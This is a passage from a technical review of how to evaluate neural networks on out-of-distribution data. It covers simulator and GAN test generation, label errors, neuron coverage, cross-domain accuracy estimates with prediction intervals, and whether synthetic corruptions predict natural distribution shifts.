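4. A separate image network measures how much the new image differs from the images already in an archive.
5. The search favours images with a low IoU that also differ from the archive, and it mixes and mutates their camera positions to make the next batch. It runs for 100 batches of 12 images.

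They repeated the experiment with images of Mars, in which the network had to find sand, soil, rocks and bedrock. They scored the network by its average IoU over these classes. The table gives the median IoU per image.

| Test images | Streets (cars) | Mars (all classes) |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 0.82 | 0.44 |
| Simulator and GAN, random scenes | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| Simulator and GAN, with search (DESIGNATE) | 0.77 | 0.49 |
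| Simulator alone, with search | 0.84 | 0.32 |

The search found harder scenes than random choice did. In at least a quarter of DESIGNATE's street images, the network identified no car pixels correctly.

However, the search deliberately looks for failures, so 0.77 is not an estimate of the network's IoU in use. The search finds certain failures but does not measure how common they are. Random scenes come closer to an estimate, but only for a car that appears at random points on the virtual road. On Mars, the random generated images were also much easier than the real ones.

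Attaoui and colleagues then retrained the network with up to 900 DESIGNATE images added to its training data. The median IoU on real street photographs rose from 0.82 to 0.90, compared with 0.84 after the same amount of extra training on Cityscapes alone and 0.85 with random generated scenes. On Mars it rose from 0.44 to 0.53, although the score at the 75th percentile fell from 0.77 to 0.69. They take the improvement as a sign that the images are realistic. It shows that the network learned something useful from them, but a network could do that and still score quite differently on generated images than on real ones.

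Many simulators can't supply the labels that DESIGNATE needs. PANGU, a simulator of planetary surfaces used by the European Space Agency, doesn't output a map of which pixels show rock and which show sand. Attaoui and Pastore (2025), in *GAN-enhanced Simulation-driven DNN Testing in Absence of Ground Truth*, therefore built ORBIT, which replaces the IoU in the search with a warning sign that requires no labels. They tried four:

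- **Flipping:** the network labels an image and its mirror image. If the two answers don't mirror each other, at least one is wrong.
- **Noise:** the network labels an image with and without added noise, and the program compares the answers.
- **Surprise:** the program measures how far the activations of the network's neurons are from those on training images.
- **Dropout:** the program switches off random neurons several times and measures how much the answer varies.

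To compare these fairly on Mars images, Attaoui and Pastore kept DESIGNATE's GAN, which needs the simulator's maps to make its images. They also used the maps to score the results, but not to guide the search. The median IoU was 0.44 with flipping, 0.48 with noise, 0.50 with surprise and 0.63 with dropout, compared with 0.50 for DESIGNATE and 0.64 for random scenes. Flipping therefore found failures at least as well as DESIGNATE, which used the correct labels in its search, while dropout did little better than random selection.

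ORBIT can also use CycleGAN, which converts the rendered image directly and requires no map. Attaoui and Pastore could not measure IoU on images generated this way, because the converted image may not match the simulator's map. The images are likely failures, but a developer can't calculate accuracy on them until people label them. For safety analysis, Attaoui and Pastore suggest grouping similar images and labelling a few from each group, such as five. That may be enough to understand a failure, but not to measure accuracy.

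### Labels that no longer fit

The score on a simulated OOD set is misleading unless the labels are still correct, the examples lie outside the training data, and the conditions are possible within the operational design domain (ODD).

Reusing a photograph's labels after altering the image can make the test results misleading. TACTIC, an older method, uses a GAN to change the weather in real photographs and keeps the original labels, on the assumption that changing the weather doesn't move the cars. When Attaoui and colleagues applied it to Cityscapes, the GAN erased the cars from the rainy and snowy-day images, but the labels still marked them as present. The median IoU for cars was therefore 10% on those images, compared with at least 80% on the sunny, night and snowy-night versions. The low score isn't evidence that the network performs poorly in bad weather.

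Even a small share of wrong labels can bias an estimate. If a share $e$ of the labels is wrong and the network classifies a share $a$ of the images correctly, its measured accuracy is about $(1-e)a$, because its correct answers on the mislabelled images count as errors. With 10% wrong labels, a network that is 80% accurate appears to be about 72% accurate.

Corrupted images can have the same problem when the corruption hides the object. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that adjust a network's internal representation of images, leaves out the highest severity of ImageNet-C because the object is often no longer visible.

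To guard against wrong labels in street scenes, DESIGNATE automatically discards an image if the network does much worse on the GAN's version of the scene than on AirSim's, since a car missing from the GAN's version would have this effect. So would a genuine failure that appears only in the realistic version, so the guard may discard some of the most informative images. Attaoui and colleagues acknowledge that only people can really judge whether an image matches its labels. Checking a random sample by hand would at least show how large $e$ is.

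### Data that are not really new

Developers often assume that a withheld group is out of distribution because it has a different name. Li and colleagues tested this assumption in materials science, with models that predict a material's formation energy, the energy change when it forms from its elements. They withheld all the materials that contained a particular element, contained any element from a particular row or column of the periodic table, or had a particular kind of crystal symmetry. They scored the predictions by $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model that always predicts the average.

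Most of these tests were easy. On a database of 146,000 materials, a neural network called ALIGNN scored above 0.95 for 85% of the withheld elements, and a much simpler model made of decision trees did so for 68%. ALIGNN also scored above 0.95 in every test that withheld one detailed symmetry class.

To find out why, Li and colleagues looked at the list of numbers the network computes internally for each material. They projected these lists onto a plane and estimated how densely the training materials lay around each withheld one. They counted a withheld material as outside the training distribution if this density was below a threshold.

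By this measure, 76% of the materials with magnesium lay inside the training data even though the training set contained no magnesium. For oxygen, 87% lay outside, and $R^2$ on those was close to 0. Of the materials with five or more elements, 92% lay inside the training data, although other researchers had presented good predictions for such materials as an emergent ability of deep learning. Symmetry is a particularly poor guide to novelty because a slight distortion changes a cubic crystal's symmetry, so a training set without cubic crystals can still contain near copies of them.

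The difference also affects whether more training data improves a network. When Li and colleagues enlarged a training set without hydrogen compounds from 10,000 to a million materials, the error on hydrogen compounds grew fivefold. More data steadily reduced the error on materials with five or more elements.

The measure of overlap is rough. A projection onto a plane loses information, the threshold is a matter of choice, and the density doesn't predict the error on an individual material well, although the average error tends to fall as density rises. But the main finding is convincing, because simple tree models also passed most of the tests. The easy tests are still useful. If users will mostly apply the network to materials like the magnesium compounds, a high score on those is the right estimate, but it would be a mistake to expect the same score on hydrogen.

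The same objection partly applies to DESIGNATE. Its GAN was trained on the tested network's training photographs, so the generated streets probably share their colours and textures. The search varies the layout of the scene, so the results give little evidence of how accurate the network would be with an unfamiliar camera or in unusual light.

Whether data are new also depends on the network. In the tests by Li and colleagues, most models described each element by properties such as its electronegativity, which places an unseen element among familiar ones. One model, based on a language model, treated each element's name as a separate symbol. It did well on a random split but was the worst in most of the tests with a withheld element.

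This makes it hard to define OOD data for networks pretrained on a large part of the web. If developers fine-tune such a network on scans from nine hospitals and withhold scans from a tenth, the withheld scans are new to the fine-tuning, but the pretraining data may have included similar ones. Developers often can't check, because they don't have the pretraining data. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the ImageNet-C corruptions, since the benchmark should test networks on novel ones, but pretraining data from the web may already include blurred and foggy photographs.

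There is some evidence that standard corruptions are a weak test for these networks. *SwordBench* applied 19 ImageNet-C corruptions to CLIP, a network trained on images and captions from the web. Gaussian noise visibly reduced accuracy only at severity 3 and above, and shot noise, which resembles the grain in a photograph taken in poor light, only at severity 4 and above. Only these two corruptions reduced accuracy consistently across different networks. Perhaps the training data already included the others, but a network might also stay accurate under corruptions that were absent from its training data. The comparison covered only two concepts.

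Developers of such networks can make the narrower claim that a condition was absent from their fine-tuning data. They can also test on photographs taken after the pretraining data were collected. This rules out exact copies, although the new photographs may closely resemble old ones.

### Conditions outside the operational design domain

A search for failures tends to find unrealistic scenes, because these make networks fail. In the AirSim simulator, the search can place the car on top of a building or directly facing another car's door. Attaoui and colleagues therefore exclude positions off the road, images without cars, and images at least 40% filled by cars. For images of Mars, they exclude those that are at least 70% sky, a limit they set after talking to representatives of the European Space Agency.

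DeepJanus, another search method, looks for pairs of similar images where the network gets one right and the other wrong. In most of the failures it found in the street scenes, the network missed distant cars only a few pixels wide. Attaoui and colleagues judged these failures irrelevant because cars so far away are unlikely to affect how the vehicle should drive.

Test images can also have an appearance that no real image would have. Without the GAN, the search in the Mars simulator lowered the median IoU to 0.32, the lowest score in the experiment. Attaoui and colleagues attribute this to the simulator's crude appearance. Choosing the test method with the lowest score would therefore have led a developer to the least realistic one.

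Exclusion rules can remove scenes that the system could meet in use. Attaoui and colleagues justify the 40% limit partly by saying that laser sensors normally stop an automated car from getting so close to another vehicle. The limit therefore relies on a different part of the system, and it excludes the pictures the camera would take if the laser sensor failed. For this reason, the developers should check each exclusion against the written ODD. Even then, some of the scenes that remain may be very rare in deployment, and none of these checks gives the generated set the same mix of conditions as the deployment.

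### Judging whether a test set is adequate

A set can pass all three checks and still be too narrow, for example if it consists of a thousand foggy pictures of one street. The simplest safeguard is to list the conditions in the ODD and count the test images for each. Another is to measure how much the images differ. The median distance between two images, on the measure that DESIGNATE uses, was 15.0 for DESIGNATE, 11.0 for random scenes and 10.1 for TACTIC, which only changed the weather in 220 existing photographs.

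Software engineers have proposed a third approach, borrowed from the testing of ordinary programs, where coverage is the share of a program's statements that the tests execute. For a DNN, neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose activation exceeds a threshold for at least one test input.

In *DeepKnowledge*, Missaoui, Gerasimou and Matragkas (2024) restrict coverage to neurons that seem to matter on new data. They start from the idea that some neurons, which they call "transfer knowledge" neurons, can apply what they learned in training to a new domain without retraining. They look for these neurons by comparing each neuron's behaviour on the training data with its behaviour on an OOD dataset.

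For every input, the method records which neuron has the highest activation and how high it is. Each neuron then has a set of preferred inputs, the ones on which it came first. If $\mu_k$ is its average activation on preferred input $k$, dividing by the total turns the activations into a probability distribution:

$$p_k = \frac{\mu_k}{\sum_l \mu_l}$$

Each neuron gets one distribution $p$ from the training data and one distribution $q$ from the OOD data. The method compares them by their Hellinger distance:

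$$HD(p,q) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\sqrt{\sum_j \left(\sqrt{p_j}-\sqrt{q_j}\right)^2}$$

The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. For $p = (0.5, 0.5)$ and $q = (0.9, 0.1)$, it is about 0.32. A low distance is supposed to mean that the neuron responds to the OOD images as it did to the training images. But the formula compares the probabilities of the same item under $p$ and $q$. The training and OOD images are different items, and Missaoui and colleagues don't explain how to pair them.

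They keep neurons with a distance between 0.01 and 0.05 that have more preferred inputs in the OOD data than in the training data, and then choose a top percentage of these. They divide each chosen neuron's activations on the training data into clusters, usually two to five. Each input falls into one cluster per neuron, which gives it one combination of clusters. The coverage score is the share of all possible combinations that occur in the test set.

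Missaoui and colleagues tested the method on small image classifiers. Coverage rose when they added more varied images. For one digit classifier, it went from 25.8% with a quarter of the test set to 37.4% with the full set. Adding adversarial images, which contain small changes designed to fool the network, raised it to about 50%. These images amounted to 30% of the test set. The last quarter of the ordinary images had added only 2 points, so the score seems to respond to unusual inputs. Plain neuron coverage stayed at 23.8% throughout.

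They also retrained the networks on images that strongly activated the chosen neurons. This raised accuracy on ordinary test images by 0.1 to 6.8 points in all five cases, whereas retraining on images picked using random neurons lowered it in four of the five. This suggests that the chosen neurons matter for accuracy on ID data, but not necessarily on OOD data.

The score depends heavily on how many neurons the tester chooses and which OOD dataset is used to choose them. Each image can reach only one combination, and the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of neurons. For a classifier of small photographs, coverage on the same test images fell from 82.7% with the top 10% of candidate neurons to 0.6% with the top 50%. For another digit classifier, coverage was 30.2% when Missaoui and colleagues used pictures of clothing to choose the neurons and 71.4% when they used handwritten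 letters and digits.

These coverage figures don't measure accuracy on shifted data, and Missaoui and colleagues don't compare coverage with accuracy. A digit classifier can't have an accuracy on pictures of clothing, since none of its ten answers is right for a shirt. Coverage also doesn't use labels, so replacing every label in a test set with a wrong one would sharply lower the measured accuracy but leave the coverage unchanged. High coverage can at best suggest that a test set is varied, and even that use is in doubt. Attaoui and Pastore cite several studies in which methods based on neuron activations were of limited help in finding inputs that make a network fail.

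## How is one estimate computed from several test sets, and how uncertain is it?

Developers who withhold several domains, or build several simulated OOD sets, get one accuracy per set. They then have to infer from these accuracies how well the network will perform on an untested domain, such as the next hospital to install it.

### Leaving out one domain at a time

With labelled data from $k$ domains, developers can use every domain for both training and testing, as long as they never test a network on a domain it trained on:

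1. Withhold domain $d$ and train a network on the other $k-1$ domains.
2. Measure this network's accuracy, $a_d$, on domain $d$.
3. Put domain $d$ back, withhold the next one and train again from the start.
4. When every domain has had its turn, summarise the $k$ accuracies.

*Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) follows the usual research version of this procedure. It sets aside 20% of each training domain for validation, keeps the version of the network that does best on that data, and uses the withheld domain only for the final score. It repeats this with three random seeds and reports the mean over the withheld domains.

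Developers usually deploy a final network trained on all the data, so the $k$ scores estimate how well the training method works on a new domain. The final network may do slightly better because its training data includes one more domain. Someone who buys a finished network can instead test it on several domains that were not in its training data.

### The mean, the worst case and a quantile

*Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of networks trained to diagnose motor faults from vibration and sound, with each of four operating conditions withheld in turn. The table gives accuracy in percent for two training methods. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) pools the training data and ignores which operating condition each example came from. MOOSA, the most accurate specialised method in this test, adds extra training tasks that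 link the two kinds of signal.

| Training | Condition 1 | Condition 2 | Condition 3 | Condition 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 42.3 | 83.9 | 76.3 | 77.2 | 69.9 |
| MOOSA | 51.1 | 93.0 | 84.9 | 83.9 | 78.2 |
| On the tested condition itself | 99.8 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 99.9 |

The mean suits a user who runs many motors and cares about the total number of errors, if the conditions are about equally common. But ERM's mean of 69.9% isn't close to its accuracy in any of the four conditions. A network trained on condition 1 is almost perfect there, so that condition isn't inherently hard.

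The worst-case accuracy, 42.3%, matters when low accuracy at even one site is unacceptable. But it is the minimum over only four domains, and adding more test domains can lower it but never raise it, so the minimums of two benchmarks with different numbers of domains are not comparable. Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, point out that a finite number of domains is not enough to find the network with the best worst-case performance over all possible domains, unless there are restrictions on how the domains may differ.

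Eastwood and colleagues propose a quantile instead. They treat domains as random draws from a distribution over domains, $\mathcal{M}$, much as images are draws from a distribution over images. If $R_e(f)$ is the average loss of network $f$ in domain $e$, they look for the network with the smallest $t$ that satisfies

$$\Pr_{e\sim\mathcal{M}}[R_e(f) \le t] \ge \alpha$$

When $\alpha = 0.9$, the network's loss is at most $t$ in 90% of domains. Setting $\alpha$ to 0.5 gives the median loss across domains, and 1 gives the worst. A hospital group that can tolerate a higher loss at one site in ten would use the 0.9 quantile.

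The training method EQRM estimates the distribution of losses from the training domains and minimises a chosen quantile of it. It smooths the distribution to allow for future domains with higher losses than any seen in training. Choosing how much to smooth means guessing how bad future domains can get.

They tested it on the 48 new camera traps from WILDS. The table gives the average loss per camera, so lower is better. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) is an older method for finding features that have the same relation to the label in every domain.

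| Training | Mean | Median | 90th percentile | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 1.31 | 0.76 | 2.73 | 5.25 |
| IRM | 1.53 | 1.24 | 2.36 | 7.46 |
| EQRM, $\alpha = 0.90$ | 0.98 | 0.63 | 1.81 | 4.48 |
| EQRM, $\alpha = 0.99$ | 0.99 | 0.64 | 2.00 | 3.55 |

The choice of summary statistic can change which network looks best. IRM is worse than ERM on the mean, the median and the worst camera, but better at the 90th percentile. The two EQRM networks have nearly the same mean, but the one trained for the more extreme quantile performs much better on its worst camera.

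Estimating quantiles of the scores across domains requires many domains. Eastwood and colleagues chose not to compare quantiles on benchmarks with four or six domains, where the lowest score is the only evidence about the lower tail. With so few domains, estimating the tail requires an assumption about the shape of the distribution.

### Six scores and a seventh domain

Suppose one network scores 0.91, 0.86, 0.78, 0.83, 0.70 and 0.88 on six withheld domains, with 10,000 test images in each. The mean $\bar{a}$ is 0.83 and the standard deviation $s$ is 0.076. If the accuracies are roughly normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for the mean over all such domains is

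$$\bar{a} \pm t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{k}}$$

With six scores, $t$ is 2.57, and the interval runs from about 0.75 to 0.91. A developer about to install the network at a seventh site needs a 95% prediction interval, which also has to allow for the difference between that site and the average:

$$\bar{a} \pm t\,s\sqrt{1+\frac{1}{k}}$$

The interval runs from about 0.61 to 1.04, though accuracy can't exceed 1. So the network could get nearly 40% of images wrong on a seventh domain, even though its mean score on the first six is respectable.

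A binomial interval for the 10,000 images from one domain would be only ±0.7 points, but it applies to that domain alone.

To see why more images hardly help, let $\tau$ be the standard deviation of the true accuracies across domains and $n$ the number of images per domain. The variance of the mean is approximately

$$\frac{1}{k}\left(\tau^2 + \frac{\bar{a}(1-\bar{a})}{n}\right)$$

Here $\tau^2$ is about 0.0058, while the term for the images is 0.000014. Cutting each test set from 10,000 images to 100 would raise the standard error of the mean only from 3.1 to 3.5 points. Testing on 24 domains instead of six, with the same mean and spread, would halve the standard error. The prediction interval would then run from 0.67 to 0.99. More domains would barely narrow the interval further, because true accuracy differs between domains.

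With fewer domains, the prediction interval can become too wide to be useful. For ERM on the four motor conditions, the same formula gives an interval from 3% to well above 100%.

Comparing two methods is easier, because both are tested on the same domains. MOOSA beat ERM by 6.8 to 9.1 points in each of the four conditions, and the 95% interval for its average advantage is 6.6 to 10.0 points. These figures somewhat overstate the advantage, since MOOSA was the best of eight specialised methods. A benchmark can therefore show which method is better even when that method's accuracy in a new domain is almost unknown.

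Many published error bars leave out the variation between domains. *DSP-Reg* (2026) repeats its experiments with three random seeds "to ensure statistical significance", which measures the variation between training runs. *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization* (2026) computes its intervals by resampling 540 training runs, but these runs cover only 12 held-out domains. *DGSAM* (2025) reports the standard deviation between test domains separately from the one between trials, which is more informative.

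### Without the bell curve

Accuracies can't exceed 1, so a normal distribution is at best a rough fit. One remedy is to compute the interval for $\ln(a/(1-a))$, which has no upper limit, and convert it back. For the six scores, this gives 0.54 to 0.96. Changing only the method moved the lower end by seven points, so the second decimal place is unreliable.

A developer can also use ranks instead of assuming a normal distribution. If the seventh domain is a random draw like the other six, it has a one-in-seven chance of having the lowest accuracy and the same chance of having the highest. The probability that it falls within the observed range, 0.70 to 0.91, is therefore 5/7, or about 71%. A developer would need 39 observed domains to raise this probability to 95%.

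Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2022), in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, extend this argument to models trained on some domains and tested on others. If each model trains on $r$ of $n$ domains, the $\tau$ quantile of the observed errors (here $\tau$ is a chosen level, such as 0.95) bounds the error in a new domain with a probability of at least

$$\tau\,\frac{n-r}{n+1}$$

A full rotation gives only a weak guarantee. With six domains, five of them used for training, the guaranteed probability is at most one in seven, though the true probability may be far higher. Developers who want a guarantee without assuming a normal distribution have to train on fewer domains and test on more.

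Andrews and colleagues applied their method to models that predict how much money people would accept in place of a gamble, using data from 44 groups of people. Within a group, a random forest usually predicted slightly better than an economic theory of risk. In a new group, the upper end of an 81% interval for the random forest's error was 6.42 times the best achievable error, compared with 2.62 times for the theory. The intervals were nearly identical when they used only groups that had faced the same gambles, which suggests that the random forest did worse because of covariate shift.

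### When the domains were hand-picked

All these intervals assume that the domains are exchangeable, meaning that the new domain could equally well have been any of the tested ones. Drawing test sites at random from the sites where the network will operate would ensure this. Simulated OOD sets are rarely made that way. For example, a tester might include fog but not hail, or run a search that favours scenes where the network fails. The standard deviation across such sets reflects the tester's choices, so a prediction interval computed from it has no clear meaning. Reporting each score with its test condition would be better.

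An average over regularly spaced conditions can also be misleading. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) trained networks on handwritten digits at five of six rotations, from 0° to 75°, and tested them on the remaining one. Accuracy was about 99% for the four middle angles, but 95.6% at 0° and 96.7% at 75°. For each middle angle, the network had trained on angles on both sides, but for the end angles it had to extrapolate. A user whose digits are rotated by 90° should expect lower accuracy than at either end, so the average of 98.0% is a poor estimate for that user.

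Real sites can also be a biased sample. Andrews and colleagues mention energy-saving experiments whose sites differed systematically from later sites. Their method allows for this if the developer can put a bound on the bias. If every kind of domain is between half and twice as likely in use as in testing, the guaranteed probability that the seventh domain is at least as good as the worst of the six drops from 86% to 60%.

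The definition of a domain also matters. Thirty of the 44 groups in the gambling data came from one paper. Treating groups as exchangeable assumes that many future groups will come from papers already in the data. Someone who wants to predict results in a new paper should instead count each paper as one domain, which gives 14. Similarly, six scanners in two hospitals count as two domains if the question is about a third hospital.

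### Choosing a model on the test domains

If developers pick the version of a network that scores highest on a withheld domain, that score overestimates the version's accuracy on the next domain.

For example, suppose that 20 versions have the same average accuracy over all domains, but their accuracies on any one domain vary around that average with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, like those of D'Amour and colleagues' ResNet-50 copies on pixelated images. The best of the 20 will score about 4.5 points above the average on the domain used to choose it, and it would keep this advantage on new images from that domain. But if the advantage is specific to that domain, the version will do no better than the others on a new one, and the estimate will be about 4.5 points too high.

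Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz made this problem widely known with DomainBed, a set of seven image datasets with several domains each. They ran nine training methods with 20 random choices of settings for each withheld domain and repeated everything three times, for a total of 45,900 trained networks. They then chose among the settings in three ways. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over withheld domains.

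| Data used to choose the settings | ERM, all seven datasets | ERM, camera traps | IRM, coloured digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out images from the training domains | 67.0 | 47.2 | 51.8 |
| Each training domain withheld in turn | 63.8 | 46.2 | 36.3 |
| Images from the test domain | 68.9 | 52.7 | 70.2 |

On a dataset of coloured digits, changing only the selection rule changed IRM's accuracy by 34 points. Colour is a shortcut that strongly predicts the label in some of the dataset's domains, but the relation is reversed in the test domain, so only accuracy there shows whether a network relies on colour.

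ERM's gain of 1.9 points from selection on the test domain also came mostly from two datasets, the coloured digits and the camera traps. It gained at most 1.4 points on the other five. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call this selection an "oracle" and don't consider it a valid way to benchmark. No method beat ERM's average by more than one point under any of the three rules, although many papers had claimed larger gains.

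Later estimates of the inflation vary widely. In *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found that selection on the test domain added 0.07 to 1.26 points on two large datasets. The gain shrank by 35% to 79% when they had to pick one group of settings for three test domains together, because settings that suit one domain by luck rarely suit all three.

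*How Far from Clinical Deployment?* (2026) reports a much larger gap for medical images. The best automatic selection rule chose networks that were on average 6.4 points, and at most 10.6 points, less accurate than the best available one. The setting is slightly different because these networks had adapted to unlabelled images from the new site. The candidates also came from several algorithms, which probably gave the oracle more to choose from. In five of the six searches in *Medical Image Segmentation* (2026), the settings that did best on ID validation data were not the best for at least one OOD test set, but the differences were small.

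Some researchers still use data from the test domain to select models. *PEER pressure* (2025) tunes its settings this way, following earlier work. *Moment Alignment* (2025) defends the practice by arguing that nobody would deploy a model without first checking it on at least a little data from the new domain. A careful hospital would do such a check, but it would then have to measure the final accuracy on separate images, and the result would apply only to that hospital.

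To avoid inflating the estimate in a rotation, developers have to choose the settings again in every round, without the withheld domain. *Bayesian Cross-Modal Alignment Learning for Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2025) describes another option, which is to reserve a domain only for validation. This also avoids the inflation, but it doesn't always find the best network. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) tests networks on new combinations of familiar attributes. There, ID validation data usually led to a better choice than a single withheld combination, but the chosen networks were still about 9 points below the oracle.

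The same problem can affect published comparisons across a whole field. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, points out that researchers keep reusing the same test domains, which gradually stop being unseen. *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026) gives an example of a reported gain that shrank when researchers reran the experiments. One method's published accuracy on the DomainBed camera traps was 56.4%, about ten points above the benchmark figure for ERM. In the rerun, the method scored 50.3% and ERM 49.0%. Selection on the test domain might explain the discrepancy, but so might other training details.

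Dong and colleagues (2026) repeated the DomainBed exercise for networks that combine video, sound and other signals. They trained 7,402 networks, chose all settings on the training domains, and found that specialised methods mostly beat ERM by small margins and that no method won consistently. The motor data are an exception, but the method that did best on one set of kitchen videos came last on the motors.

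Pretraining can also leak information about the withheld domains, and no selection rule can prevent this. Yu and colleagues trained only the last layer of a network pretrained on ImageNet, and it scored higher on a dataset of household objects than a fully fine-tuned network (67.9% against 65.5%). They take this as a sign that much of the accuracy on the withheld domains came from ImageNet. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, sorted test images by how well a pretrained network already matched them with the right label. After fine-tuning on other domains, accuracy was close to perfect on the best-matched images and could be near zero on the worst-matched. A high mean over withheld domains may therefore depend largely on how many of their images the pretrained network already matched well with the right label.

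### The same procedure in medicine

Medical statisticians use the same rotation for models that predict a patient's risk, and call it internal–external cross-validation. The guide *Developing clinical prediction models* recommends it for data that fall into clusters such as hospitals or countries. In its example, researchers tested models for patients with HIV by leaving out Côte d'Ivoire, South Africa and Malawi in turn.

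Medical researchers more often analyse how the results vary. They treat each hospital's result as a small study and combine the results in a random-effects meta-analysis, which estimates both the average performance and the true variation between hospitals. *Perinatal risk assessment in pregnancies complicated by early‐onset fetal growth restriction* did this for a model that predicts serious harm to babies who grow too slowly in the womb. The combined AUC was 0.82, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.80 to 0.85, and it varied between hospitals no more than chance would explain. The average level of predicted risk was less reliable. The researchers attributed 83% of the variation in it to real differences between hospitals, and most of this came from one hospital with few patients. So a model can rank patients equally well at every hospital and still predict risks that are too high or too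 low at a particular one.

The confidence interval of 0.80 to 0.85 describes the average hospital. *Hospital length of stay prediction for general surgery and total knee arthroplasty* explains that a prediction interval is always wider, because it covers the result in one new population. *AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults* combined 34 reports on models that predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and found an average AUC of 0.913, with a confidence interval of 0.887 to 0.933. The prediction interval for a new clinical setting was much wider, from 0.660 (not much better than guessing) to 0.983 (almost perfect). The reports covered different models and definitions of sepsis, so part of this range comes from the models rather than the hospitals, and a single model's AUC might vary less between hospitals.

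## Do results on simulated shifts carry over to real ones?

Developers test on altered or rendered images because these are easy to make, but they want to know how accurate a network will be in real hospitals, roads and forests. Ideally, a network would have about the same accuracy on the simulated set as on the real shift. If the accuracies differ, a simulated set can still be useful as long as the network that does best on it also does best on the real data. Most research is about whether networks rank the same on both, because researchers can check this by running many networks on the same datasets.

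### Corruptions and natural shifts

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) evaluated 204 ImageNet classifiers in 213 test conditions. They call a shift synthetic if it comes from modifying existing images, for example by adding noise or fog, and natural if the images are unmodified. Their seven natural shifts include ImageNetV2 (the new ImageNet test images of Recht and colleagues), ObjectNet and several sets of video frames.

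Robustness is hard to compare because more accurate networks tend to do better on every test set. In an example from the paper, network $a$ is 80% accurate on the ordinary test set and 75% on the shifted one, while network $b$ is 90% and 76% accurate. Network $b$ is the better choice for the shifted data, yet it lost 14 points and $a$ lost only 5. To separate robustness from general accuracy, Taori and colleagues fitted a curve to 78 standard networks, trained on ImageNet without any special measures. The curve $\beta(x)$ gives the accuracy to expect on the shifted set from a network with ordinary accuracy $x$. The effective robustness of a network is how far it exceeds this expectation:

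$$\rho(f) = A_Q(f) - \beta(A_P(f))$$

Suppose standard networks with ordinary accuracies of 80% and 90% usually score 66% and 79%, respectively, on the shifted set. Then $a$ has an effective robustness of 9 points, and $b$ has an effective robustness of −3 points.

Taori and colleagues then checked whether effective robustness to corruptions predicts effective robustness on ImageNetV2. Across the non-standard networks, the correlation was 0.24, so one accounts for about 6% of the variance in the other. For adversarial attacks, the correlation was −0.05. The other natural shifts led to similar conclusions.

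Some single corruptions, such as changed brightness and Gaussian blur, were better predictors than the average over all corruptions, so a developer could perhaps use one of them to compare networks. But networks trained on brightened or blurred images gained little effective robustness on new datasets.

Training on much more data was the main thing that helped, but it helped only a little. In the best case on ImageNetV2, it reduced the drop in accuracy from 8.6 to 7.5 points, but one network trained on 300 million images had an effective robustness slightly below zero.

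Training that gives a network high effective robustness can also make it less accurate on shifted data. On two sets of video frames, networks trained to resist adversarial attacks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 and 4.9 points. But the ResNet-50 versions were on average 8.5 and 0.7 points less accurate on the shifted frames than the same network without this training. They did better than standard networks with the same ordinary accuracy, but the training had lowered their ordinary accuracy by enough to outweigh the gain in robustness.

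ImageNet-A, another of the natural sets, contains only photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified. Networks with lower ImageNet accuracy than ResNet-50 scored close to chance on it. Above that level, each extra point on ImageNet came with at least 8 more on ImageNet-A. A test set made from one network's failures is hard for that network and weaker ones, but may soon become easy as networks improve. The scenes that DESIGNATE finds by searching for a network's failures may have the same problem when developers reuse them to test the network's successor.

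Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, had more success with synthetic changes. They collected ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes, and introduced DeepAugment, which alters training images artificially. A network trained with DeepAugment and AugMix, a similar method, was 46.8% accurate on ImageNet-R, compared with 37.2% for a network pretrained on ten times as much ordinary data. The network trained on altered images also did better on ImageNet-C, with a mean corruption error of 53.6 compared with 65.8.

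On ImageNet-A, however, the network trained on more data was more accurate (11.4% compared with 3.9%). Robustness to corruptions was therefore associated with better results on one natural shift and worse results on another. This may be because paintings and sculptures lack the usual textures of objects, and altering the training images teaches a network to rely less on texture. Even on ImageNet-R, Taori and colleagues found that some networks with extra training data had higher effective robustness (up to 29.1 points) than the combination of DeepAugment and AugMix (11.2 points).

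### Choosing better corruptions

Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, looked for corruptions that better predict robustness to natural shifts. They were concerned about redundancy, because a network that resists one kind of noise tends to resist others. A benchmark with many kinds of noise and few colour changes therefore gives noise too much weight.

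They built more balanced benchmarks as follows:

1. They took 40 corruptions and measured how much training on one of them helped a network with each of the others.
2. They used these scores to group the corruptions into six categories. Five of them roughly correspond to spatial changes, blur, lighting, fine-grained artefacts and colour, and the other is a mixture.
3. They put together random benchmarks with a fixed number of categories and the same number of corruptions from each, 1,000 benchmarks per combination.
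4. They measured how much accuracy 21 networks lost on each benchmark and on five natural test sets, and calculated the correlation.

Benchmarks with more varied corruptions correlated better with the natural sets. The average correlation was 0.67 for benchmarks with six corruptions from only two categories, 0.72 for those with one corruption from each of the six categories, and 0.75 for those with three from each. ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P, a related benchmark of short image sequences, both had lower correlations, between 0.65 and 0.70. The exception was ImageNetV2, where both of these older benchmarks had correlations above 0.85 and the benchmarks balanced across categories had only 0.79.

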